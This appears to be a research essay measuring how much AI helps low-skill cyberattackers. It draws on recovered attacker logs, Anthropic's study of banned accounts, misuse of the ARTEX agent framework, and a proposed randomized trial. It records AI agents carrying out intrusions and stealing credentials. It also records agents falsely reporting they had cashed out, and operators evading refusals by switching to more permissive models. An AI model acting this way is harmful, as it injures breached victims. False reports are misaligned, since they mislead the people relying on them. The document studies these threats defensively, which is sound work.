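|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate attacker, low to medium | Large: plans and instructions | Unclear | Large | Unclear |
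| Young man in Addis Ababa, low | Small, mainly about making money | Small | Small | Nearly all the hacking |
| Builder of the traffic-flooding tool, low | Some basic questions | Large, with growing refusals | Large | None described |
| Bulk-mail operator, weak at programming but strong at email | Some, including legal questions | Large: the operator often reported the faults | Small | Large |
| Portuguese-speaking tester, junior to intermediate | Some basic questions | Some | Some | Large |
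| Operator in Zhuhai, 7 May session only, high | None recovered | None recovered | None recovered | All of the recorded work |
| Password collector, moderate | Some, about their own code | Large | Some | Unclear |

In the records of the less skilled operators, help with execution clearly takes up more space than explanation. The FortiGate attacker is the main exception, and the evidence in that case comes from files that would not show whether someone had read an explanation and then closed it.

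The percentages would depend heavily on what the investigators counted. Suppose a user asks a model ten questions about how things work, then gives it two tasks, and the agent runs 200 commands for each task. Explanation makes up 83% of the user's requests but only 2% of the model's actions, if each answer and each command counts as one action. The ten answers may have mattered more than all 400 commands, or not at all. To measure how much each kind of help mattered, someone would have to go through the log and note which kind came just before each failing step began to work.

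### Who leaves records behind

All these records became available because somebody made a mistake, and careless attackers are probably less skilled on average. Suppose that equal numbers of skilled and unskilled attackers use AI, and that 10% of the unskilled and 1% of the skilled leave their logs exposed. Ten of every eleven recovered logs would then come from unskilled attackers, so a researcher relying on them would conclude that most attackers who use AI are unskilled, when only half are.

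This bias matters less for a question about low-skill attackers, but it doesn't disappear. A careful beginner might read the answers, try the commands on a practice machine and keep the logs off other people's servers. That person would probably ask for more explanation than the young man in Addis Ababa did, and investigators would be less likely to find the conversation.

Recovered logs will also contain a larger share of delegation and a smaller share of explanation than attackers' AI use as a whole, because of where the software stores its records. Coding agents write logs to the disk of the machine where they work, which for an attacker is often a server exposed to the internet. A person who asks a chatbot for advice in a web browser at home leaves nothing on that server. Some of the imbalance in the table above must come from this difference, but how much cannot be determined from the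 logs.

The recovered logs also leave out people who gave up early. Someone who asked twenty questions, failed to break into anything and lost interest left no server of stolen data for investigators to find. The logs are therefore useless for estimating how often beginners succeed with AI, however detailed they are about those who did.

An AI agent's mistake can also expose an attacker's records. Unit 42 found that the operator in Zhuhai had emptied folders after using them. But the agent, responding to a Telegram command, started a file server in the operator's home directory and exposed the entire workspace to the internet. If agents keep making such mistakes, investigators will recover more records from skilled and careful attackers, though mostly from those who delegate work to agents.

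## What 832 banned accounts used a model for

An AI company holds its users' conversations, so if it notices attackers, it can study even those who never expose a server. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that AI can now carry out the later steps of an intrusion for people who lack the skill to do them. The study covers far more people than the recovered session logs, but it records only which techniques people used AI for, not what kind of help they got.

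### From conversations to labels

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The study includes only some of the accounts it banned that year, those with enough detail to identify the techniques involved. The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, which groups techniques under 14 "tactics", or aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection and taking data out.

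The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The average of 16.7 actions per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account, so an "action" is probably one technique in one account, however often the user returned to it. If so, asking one question about a technique counts the same as having an agent use it 200 times.

| What people used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
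|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The last figure represents 54 accounts. It may be low because few attackers got into a network, not because few wanted AI's help once inside. If only 60 of the 832 had got into a network with more than one machine, 54 would be 90% of them. If 500 had, it would be 11%. Guru and colleagues don't report how many got in. The record also ends when Anthropic bans an account, so we can't tell what someone banned while still building malware would have asked for later.

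### How the risk score works

Each account also received a score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic calls the AI Risk Enablement Score:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

"Threat" covers the user's intent, technical skill, attempts to evade detection, and other intelligence about the user. "Vulnerability" here means how far the model could enable the harm the user asked for. It also includes points for how the user reached the model. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest because they can automate actions. "Impact" covers actual and potential consequences.

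Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to flag cases that multiplication would miss, such as a beginner who means no harm but accidentally produces working attack code, or a criminal who has made working malware but, as far as anyone knows, hasn't used it. They acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

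Addition also gives very different accounts the same score.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminal who gets a little help | 30 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Beginner whose agent does nearly everything | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 |

Only the second account would suggest that AI lets unskilled people do what they otherwise couldn't. A rise in the total score could come from more capable users, more capable models or more harmful consequences, so the three parts have to be looked at separately.

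### Whether low-skill attackers are reaching later stages

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that AI is helping low-skill attackers do work that used to require skill. The least skilled users applied AI to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20, a small gap if using a wide range of techniques was once a sign of skill. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of AI for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Work inside a network used to require technical knowledge, so if unskilled people can now do it, the model is presumably supplying what they lack. Help Net Security headlined its report on the study *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

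The technique counts do little to support this argument. A single request for a program that hides itself, switches off antivirus software, collects passwords and sends them to a server covers at least four techniques, and the beginner who makes it may never attack anyone. Beginners could also use a wide range of techniques before AI by downloading someone else's malware. The study has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it can't show whether the gap between 16 and 20 is narrower than it used to be.

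A late-stage label has the same problem. Guru and colleagues take the growth in account discovery as a sign that more users had already got into a network, but a person can ask for a tool with that feature before choosing a victim. The researchers also describe the change as only a "subtle directional shift", and they don't say whether the 8.9% increase is relative or in percentage points.

A count of the unskilled users among the 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network would be much better evidence. Guru and colleagues say they saw more low- and mid-skill users using AI in live operations in the second half of the year, but they give no number. Anthropic's reading would be hard to dispute if 30 of the 54 were beginners, while the press headline would have little support if only two were.

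Such a count would need a reliable measure of skill. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, partly by how much expertise the work required. When an agent does advanced work, this method may credit the user with the agent's skill. Some beginners at late stages would then appear in the data as experts, and the figures could understate how true Anthropic's claim is. The method may also underrate experts, because an expert in a hurry may type prompts as short as a beginner's.

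Both kinds of error would also weaken any link between skill and the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28, which means skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest, and they conclude that skill is a weak guide to how much a person gains from AI. Removing skill from the score also left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But skill is only one part of a component worth 35 points out of 100, so the ranking would probably have stayed much the same whatever skill contributed.

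### Why more accounts rated as risky

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that the majority of accounts in the second half were rated medium, so at most about 6% were rated high or critical.

What people used AI for changed much less than the ratings did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the balance between early and late stages was stable. Guru and colleagues still say the growth was concentrated in accounts using AI for the most harmful activities, such as moving through networks and stealing stored login details.

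Movement through networks can't explain all of the increase in accounts rated medium or higher. If each half of the year contained 416 accounts, the number with those ratings rose by about 94, from 139 to 233. Only 54 accounts used AI to move through a network in the entire year, so even if all of them were in the second half, about 40 of the additional accounts would need another explanation. Other late-stage techniques may explain some of these, but none distinguished the high-scoring accounts nearly as well.

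A fixed cut-off can also make a modest change look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), raising the average by about six points would increase the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could have raised the average. Anthropic may have become better at catching dangerous users, or at finding evidence of everything a user did. More thorough evidence would probably also have increased the number of techniques found per account, but the median number did not change, so the first explanation is more likely. In that case, Anthropic caught a different mix of attackers, and attackers in general may not have changed.

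Improved models could have had a similar effect. Because the score includes the model's capacity to enable harm, the same person making the same request could score higher with a newer model. The higher score would reflect a real increase in the help available, but it wouldn't show that anyone had reached a later stage. Anthropic could test these explanations by publishing the average of each component of the score for each half of the year.

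### The campaign that scored 100

The highest possible score went to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The operators connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools so it could run them itself. According to Guru and colleagues, the agent mapped the victims' systems, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login keys and used them to move through a victim's cloud network. It decided what to examine next, while people set the goals and directed the final transfer of the data.

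GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques than that. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the system the operators had built around the model, which let the model carry out one stage after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no label for such a system, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

The most dangerous case in the study therefore stood out for how much the attacker delegated to the model, which the technique labels don't record. But people who can build a system for delegating attacks aren't low-skill attackers, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. The degree of autonomy is also disputed. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate when attackers use AI this way.

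Around 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface had risk scores about as high as those who used only coding agents. This is weak evidence that delegation makes little difference, because the choice of software is a poor guide to the kind of help a person got. Someone can have Claude Code write malware on their own computer without giving it access to a victim's systems, which is tool-writing, and two-thirds of the accounts wanted malware. The similar scores are also puzzling, because the formula gives more points for using agents than for using chat. Either the extra points are few, or the chat users scored higher on something else.

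### Labelling the same actions by kind of help

The conversations behind the study should show what kind of help the model gave, just as the session logs recovered from attackers' servers show who fixed a failed step. Each of the 13,873 actions could have a second label for the kind of help. For account discovery, that label would separate four situations that now look identical.

| Kind of help | What the conversation would contain |
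|---|---|
| Explanation | The user asks what sorts of account a company network has and why they matter |
| Debugging | The user pastes in the error from a tool that failed to list the accounts, and the model corrects it |
| Tool-writing | The user asks for a program that lists accounts, and the model writes one |
| Delegation | An agent lists the accounts on the victim's network and decides which to try |

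The researchers would have to work from the conversations, since a summary that mentions "account discovery" usually omits this distinction. They should also record whether Claude complied or refused, and whether the step ran on a real target and worked. As with Cisco's logs, one person should rate skill from the opening prompts alone, and someone else should label what came later. At least two people should label the same actions independently, because debugging is hard to tell from tool-writing when a model repairs a script by rewriting most of it.

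Movement through networks makes up 0.7% of the actions, or about 97, so a small team could label all of them and compare them with a random sample of several hundred early-stage actions. It would support the execution view if the low-skill users mostly delegated the late steps, and the knowledge view if they asked for explanations and then ran the steps themselves. The answer would still be rough. If 18 of the 54 users were unskilled and 13 of those 18 delegated, the share would be 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 88%.

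A model could do the labelling faster, but the researchers would have to check its work. Hughes and colleagues had a small open-weight model sort forum threads into categories, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. About 80% of the threads it picked out as relevant were about AI and coding, but it almost always chose the wrong category. A stronger model would probably do better, but the difference between explaining a step and fixing it is at least as fine as the distinctions this one missed.

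### The same accounts in Verizon's report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual survey of security breaches, also covers attackers' use of AI. Its figures come from 11 of the 12 months of Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm Anthropic's findings. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon's analysis covered 793 malicious actors, with a median of 15 techniques each. Verizon's web page misstates this median as the number of different attack techniques that generative AI now supports, and misprints it as "15%". Together, the accounts used 482 techniques over the full year.

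Verizon's analysis also compares the AI-assisted malware work with malware that already existed. According to theCUBE Research, most of that work involved well-known techniques with many public examples, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved less common techniques with few examples. Most of these people therefore probably didn't get secret or novel knowledge from Claude. A beginner may still need an explanation of a technique that every professional knows, but anyone who only wanted a program that used it could often have downloaded one. AI would have had to help those people by adapting the program to their purpose or getting it to run.

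### What forums show that bans miss

Anthropic can ban only the people it recognises as malicious, and a request for working ransomware is easier to recognise as malicious than a question about how ransomware spreads, which could come from a student. The banned accounts therefore probably show more tool-writing and delegation, and less explanation, than attackers' use of AI as a whole. They will also lack much of the ordinary programming that Hughes and colleagues found many forum members use Claude for, because code for a fraudulent shop looks much like code for an honest one.

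An attacker can also switch to another company's model, where Anthropic can't see what they do. On the forums, ways around the safeguards of mainstream models often stopped working within days, and many members said that the Chinese model DeepSeek was less restricted than American ones. Forum members also trade accounts, so the number of banned accounts may be higher or lower than the number of people who used them.

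Forum posts can cover users of any model, but only those who choose to post. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments published between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from building technical capability to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

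AI came up in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. Only eight were in the communities for the last two stages, defrauding banks and laundering money. Those communities are small, but at the forum's average rate they would have had about 52. AI was not mentioned in the banking community until 18 months after ChatGPT's release, or in the laundering community until 27 months after.

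This resembles Anthropic's finding that people mostly use AI to prepare attacks. But the stages don't match closely, since laundering money is a different problem from moving through a network. A mention of ChatGPT may also be a joke or a complaint. Sundriyal and colleagues assigned stages by community, so a post in the hacking section about using AI to deceive a bank would count as early. Most importantly, people discuss methods more freely than crimes in progress, so forum posts about AI would be concentrated in the early stages even if attackers used it equally throughout.

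Sundriyal and colleagues say their results only partly support the idea that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. They can't tell whether AI isn't very useful in the later stages, hasn't spread there yet, or is already used there by people who don't mention it on a forum. An AI company could find some of this unmentioned use in its records, but only among people who used its model and whose requests revealed what they were doing.

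## ARTEX, a tool that runs the steps for its user

An AI company cannot follow a banned attacker who moves to another company's model, and since July 2026 free software has made that move as easy as changing a setting. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It has no model of its own. In *ARTEX explained*, Shivam (2026) describes how the user connects it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, then gives it a target and a goal in ordinary language. The software divides the goal into tasks for AI agents, which run existing security tools and choose their next steps from the results. The user can watch on a dashboard and step in.

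Anyone can download ARTEX and delegate the steps of an intrusion to it. Its users don't have to build a system like GTG-1002's, so misuse of ARTEX is a better test than the GTG-1002 case of whether agents let unskilled people carry out intrusions.

### Removal and copies

The developer, who goes by Autumn-27, released ARTEX on GitHub in late July, and attackers were using it by August. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to attack South Korean financial institutions. The next day the developer disowned the attacks and withdrew the code, but other people already had copies. The Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda began using ARTEX nine days later. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) describes archived, translated and rebranded versions that stayed in circulation, and there is also a paid edition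 called ARTEX PRO. Attackers have since misused at least one descendant, AntiFox, to search for login details, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control page open to anyone. About 650 had identical settings and sat in two blocks of hosting, leaving roughly 815 that look like separate installations. Some will belong to security staff, and scanners cannot see installations behind a firewall. Censys also found that 155 of the machines ran at least one other program it classes as a threat, but that class includes an ordinary scanning tool by ARTEX's developer.

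### What the FBI reported

In an advisory issued on 13 November 2026, the FBI said that ARTEX "enables threat actors with minimal technical expertise to conduct complex, multi-target operations simultaneously" (quoted in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, 2026). No official body has said more directly that AI helps low-skill attackers with execution. However, Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out that the advisory summarises 11 earlier reports and adds no new incidents. The FBI's statement is therefore a judgement about what the software makes possible, and its strength depends on the cases in those reports.

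One of the FBI's most repeated findings is that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* traces this finding to Microsoft, which saw that speed in several attacks by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The three-hour figure therefore describes an organised group's fastest attacks, and a beginner with the same software might take much longer or never gain that access.

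The advisory also covers the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. According to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, these institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

In October, Storm-0940 compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, whose software IT companies use to manage their clients' systems. From there it tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, according to the advisory. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the compromise "enabled access" to all of them, but the FBI, in a 17 November statement quoted by A News (2026), referred to "attempted authentication", meaning attempts to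 sign in. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers did compromise, about 7% of the total.

Attempted sign-ins are a poor measure of harm because they take almost no effort. At the campaign's peak the attackers made 2,900 attempts a minute, enough to try one password on each of the 2,250 organisations in 47 seconds. Software without AI has long been able to make sign-in attempts this quickly.

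An attack on the European Commission in October did visible harm but provides little evidence about the attackers. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that it lasted ten days and disrupted the systems staff use for payroll, leave and medical claims. The cybersecurity service of the EU institutions said the attackers had used ARTEX. The Commission may have caused some of the disruption itself, since it took several applications offline as a precaution. It had not established whether anyone stole data, and nobody had claimed responsibility.

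### What the agents claimed to have done

Researchers at the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left the entire database open. This let the researchers read both the operators' instructions and the agents' work. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes an operator who had agents attack ten shops that sign iPhone apps outside Apple's own store, in order to steal the certificates that make an app installable. Over about two weeks, the operator mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents took more than 300 certificates with their passwords, checked them, and found three that were fully usable.

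Another operator named 13 sites that trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games as targets. According to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), the agents spent about five days on them and collected over 190,000 sets of login details for one game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which implies about 6,000 live logins.

A third operator wanted cryptocurrency and set 292 objectives. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings and got into databases, but the operator earned nothing. When a service returned the word "success", some agents said they had cashed out, but the operator's wallet was empty.

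Most of the ARTEX campaigns show the same gap between the larger number and the confirmed one. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives two CrowdStrike figures for Vapor Panda's victims, one counting likely intrusions and the other counting only confirmed activity after a break-in.

| Campaign | Larger figure | Narrower figure |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise's customers | Sign-in attempts on more than 2,250 organisations | At least 162 compromised |
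| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations targeted, about 140 of them probably breached | Nine with confirmed activity after the break-in |
| App-signing certificates | More than 300 stolen | Three fully usable |
| Game accounts | More than 190,000 sets of login details | About 3.3% of a sample worked |
| Cryptocurrency | 230 findings | No money |

The narrower figures are also incomplete, because nine is only the number CrowdStrike could confirm, and investigators cannot examine every network. But anyone who took the agents' own reports at face value would badly overestimate what the agents achieved.

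Amazon runs decoy systems that imitate popular services to attract attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents sent these decoys requests that contained records of their own campaigns, including the names of hundreds of targets. In the main campaign, the agents stole keys that give paid access to AI models and used them to pay for more searching. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), Amazon could not verify what the agents reported doing on systems it did not monitor, and it had only moderate confidence that they were running on ARTEX. The records are therefore weak evidence of how often the operators succeeded, though they are good evidence of what the operators wanted. The false cash-outs in Check Point's data show why this caution is right.

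### No new capability, and still an uplift

The UK's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and it named ARTEX as the main framework. Yet none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists them as badly protected interfaces between programs, default or leaked passwords, and configuration mistakes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools the agents run "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The NCSC presumably means that the typical attacker could already get these tools. It also called the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect.

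In the same post, the NCSC said such frameworks bring "an uplift in capability". They work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale.

An uplift in execution would resolve the apparent contradiction between the NCSC and the FBI, and perhaps within the NCSC's own statements. ARTEX's agents run programs that were already available, so the tools are no more powerful than before. But having a tool is different from getting it to work, as people who paid for help with WebAttacker found twenty years ago. Someone who could download all of these programs, but could not choose between them or recover when one failed, gains a good deal from software that does both. The NCSC is also describing the typical attacker, whereas the FBI is describing someone with minimal expertise.

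Even with this reconciliation, beginners may still have lacked knowledge as well as the ability to carry out an attack. The NCSC's judgement rules out only secret or novel knowledge, and an agent that picks the right tool still supplies ordinary knowledge.

Greater speed, larger scale and lower cost are forms of uplift, even when nobody learns or invents a technique. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that attackers working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while with ARTEX the figure could exceed 1,500. That 37-fold increase in commands does not imply an equal increase in break-ins, because an agent can waste hundreds of commands on dead ends. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon observed an agent carry out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of its decoys. The agent tried five ways of extracting the fake data, changing its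 method each time one failed. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that no human was directing it. The agent did its own debugging, but the decoy was an easy target because it handed out fake passwords.

Enough speed can also raise the chance of breaking into a particular target. Suppose a company has left one password file exposed among 1,000 web addresses, and a person gives up after checking 50. The person has a 5% chance of finding the file. An agent that checks all 1,000 is certain to find it, which is an efficacy uplift of 20, even though the person already knew how to check an address. If the company blocks any visitor after 200 requests, the agent's chance drops to 20% and the uplift to 4. Searching this way creates the noise that the NCSC describes, and how much that noise hinders the attacker depends on whether anyone is watching.

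Lower costs make less profitable targets worth attacking. Check Point estimated that model usage for the two-week certificate operation cost $700 to $1,500, or $70 to $150 for each of the ten shops. A thief who expects to make $200 from a small business might well spend $100 to attack it, but will not spend a week on it. The estimate excludes servers and the operator's time, and it is based on official prices, which an attacker with stolen keys does not pay.

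The rise that the NCSC saw may partly reflect investigators getting better at recognising these attacks. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in just part of October, but ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, so attacks became easier to identify once investigators knew what to look for. The NCSC's judgement about capability may also soon be out of date. It concerns attacks that relied largely on cheap models, whereas stronger OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened network in December. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said that this simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

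### Who the users were

The best-documented users were not beginners. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Meyers considers the group already sophisticated. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group's operator, in an attack on a Greek government body, gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory as well as a goal. The copy contained keys that had probably never been changed, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. A beginner would not have had the file, and might not have realised that four-year-old keys were worth trying.

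A South Korean gang offers the nearest thing to a comparison of the same people before and after they used AI. Police say seven suspects hacked about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026, and *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they used AI tools on 60 of these. The alleged ringleader began using generative AI extensively in August, according to *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* (Korea JoongAng Daily). If all 60 attacks came after that, the gang went from hacking about three organisations a month to about 24. The increase may be smaller, because some of the 60 may have come earlier. iAfrica lists the gang among ARTEX's users, although neither newspaper names the tool.

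If the figures are roughly right, the tool greatly increased the gang's throughput. The ringleader had apparently become a capable hacker without AI. Police believe he had taught himself from blogs and YouTube videos, and he had worked in penetration testing. The extra break-ins did not make the gang rich. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* cites a South Korean broadcaster's report that one company paid 300,000 won ($226).

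The attacker who stole from the South Korean financial institutions is more relevant to the question of low-skill attackers. CrowdStrike thinks this was probably one person in China who wanted money. Someone working alone can still be skilled, and this person ran Claude Code and Grok alongside ARTEX, which suggests some experience with such software. CrowdStrike found prompts and session histories that the attacker had left in open folders. The opening prompts would best show what this person knew, but the published accounts do not describe them.

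Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report on these attacks, told iTnews that the activity was the work of "unsophisticated skids firing into the sky to see what would happen". He has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so his view deserves some weight, but it fits poorly with CrowdStrike's description of Vapor Panda unless he meant other users. ARTEX is noisy whoever runs it, so it is hard to judge an attacker's skill from the traces of an attack.

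The operators whose databases Check Point read sent the agents messages that required almost no technical knowledge, and the agents still got into real systems, much as Claude Code solved practice challenges in RAND's repeat. This is the best evidence in the ARTEX cases for the FBI's claim about minimal expertise. It shows that these operators did not need to use much skill, but they may still have had more, since an expert would also type "What's the progress?" They had also set up the software, and at least one knew of a grey market in app certificates and what a stolen one might be worth.

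Refusals were a minor obstacle. Check Point saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

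## A trial design that separates the kinds of help

The operator who kept asking ARTEX's agents "What's the progress?" may have needed them for everything, or may have been able to work alone after a good explanation. We can't tell which from the incident records, because they contain only the help the operator chose. A trial could randomly assign people to different kinds of help and compare how far they get. RAND's trial combined explanation, debugging and tool-writing in one chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of each.

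The closest precedent is a study of planning attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote attack plans, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used AI. Some participants had a model from the start. Others planned without one on the first day, and some of them revised their plans with a model on the second. The study could therefore estimate the benefit of help with writing a new plan ("generative" uplift) separately from the benefit of help with improving an existing one ("revisionist" uplift). In an intrusion, these two kinds of help would roughly correspond to help with writing tools and help with debugging.

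The estimate of revisionist uplift compares people's second-day plans with their own first-day plans. Nobody revised without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from another day's work. A cyber trial should therefore give people without AI a second try at their failed steps too.

### Five groups and one model

All participants would have internet access, including to free tools, and four of the five groups would each also get one kind of help.

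| Group | What the AI provides | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Nothing | All AI, including summaries in search results |
| Explanation | Answers about what a technique is, when it applies and what to try next | Code, commands and anything copied from the participant's screen |
| Debugging | Diagnosis and repair of a step that the participant has tried and failed | Requests for a new tool or for the next step |
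| Tool-writing | Working code without comments, based on the participant's description | Explanations and error messages |
| Delegation | An agent that takes a goal and runs the steps | The agent's commentary, except whether it is running, stopped or finished |

All four AI groups should use the same version of the same model. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem with RAND's two studies, in which the agent also ran on a newer model than the chatbots did.

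The boundaries between the kinds of help need rules that software can apply. Instructions can be so detailed that they amount to a script, so the explanation group's chatbot should withhold anything a participant could paste in and run. A novice in the debugging group who never manages a first attempt has nothing to repair, so debugging help would look useless even though that person never received it. The researchers should therefore report how many people in that group had a failed step to submit.

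An agent chooses steps as well as carrying them out, so the researchers should split the delegation group in two. Half the participants would get an ordinary agent, and the other half would get one that carries out only the steps they name. If both halves did equally well, choosing the steps was not what held novices back. If only the half with the ordinary agent succeeded, the agent's choice of steps mattered a great deal.

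### Practice systems and step scores

The practice systems have to be harder than RAND's challenges, all of which an agent solved in under an hour. Nearly everyone in the delegation group might finish those challenges, so the trial could not show whether explanation adds anything for people who have an agent. The trial needs some tasks that a few people can finish with only the internet and others on which the agent sometimes fails.

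The trial also needs some form of defence. Automatically locking out anyone who makes too many noisy attempts is less realistic than using the active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues want, but it treats all five groups alike.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In a cyber trial, the software would record that someone could not get into a practice network, then give them a working login so they could continue. Everyone would then attempt the late steps, so the results for those steps would not be limited to people who had passed the early ones.

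In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a protein. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, nine of the ten passed the first day. On the second day, three of five passed with ChatGPT and one of four without it, and everyone who reached the third day passed. By these scores, the second day was evidently the bottleneck, but ten people are far too few to show that AI helped with it.

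Participants rescued with a working login may find the next step artificially hard, because they missed what they would have learned about the network by breaking in themselves. Some tasks should therefore run from start to finish without rescue. The complete runs would measure how often novices succeed, and the segmented ones would show where each kind of help matters.

### Why the outcome measure matters

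Two biology trials with overlapping sets of mid-2025 models reached very different results. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, people worked on biology questions and problems at computers, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet.

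The difference between answering questions and doing the work probably explains much of this contrast, but the participants and the tasks differed too. The laboratory trial is a cleaner comparison because it measured the same people in more than one way. The AI group did no better at completing the series, but at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got past the step. This count overstates the evidence, because a person who gets ahead early usually stays ahead at later steps. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

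An intrusion resembles the computer-based trial because most of it is typing, but it also resembles the laboratory trial because a correct answer alone doesn't get anyone into a system. A cyber trial should therefore measure both the quality of participants' plans and the steps they complete. Before each step, participants in all five groups would write down what they intended to do and why, and specialists who didn't know which group each participant was in would grade these plans. If the explanation group wrote much better plans than the internet-only group but completed no more steps, knowledge was not the bottleneck. If its plans were no better, participants had not absorbed the explanations, and the trial would provide little evidence about what people can do when they understand them.

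### Coding the transcripts

Participants assigned to receive only explanation may still get other kinds of help. Two people should therefore label each exchange as explanation, debugging, tool-writing or delegation, without knowing whether the step succeeded. Otherwise, they might label an answer as debugging just because the step worked afterwards. They will still know which group the participant was in, because they can tell from the transcript.

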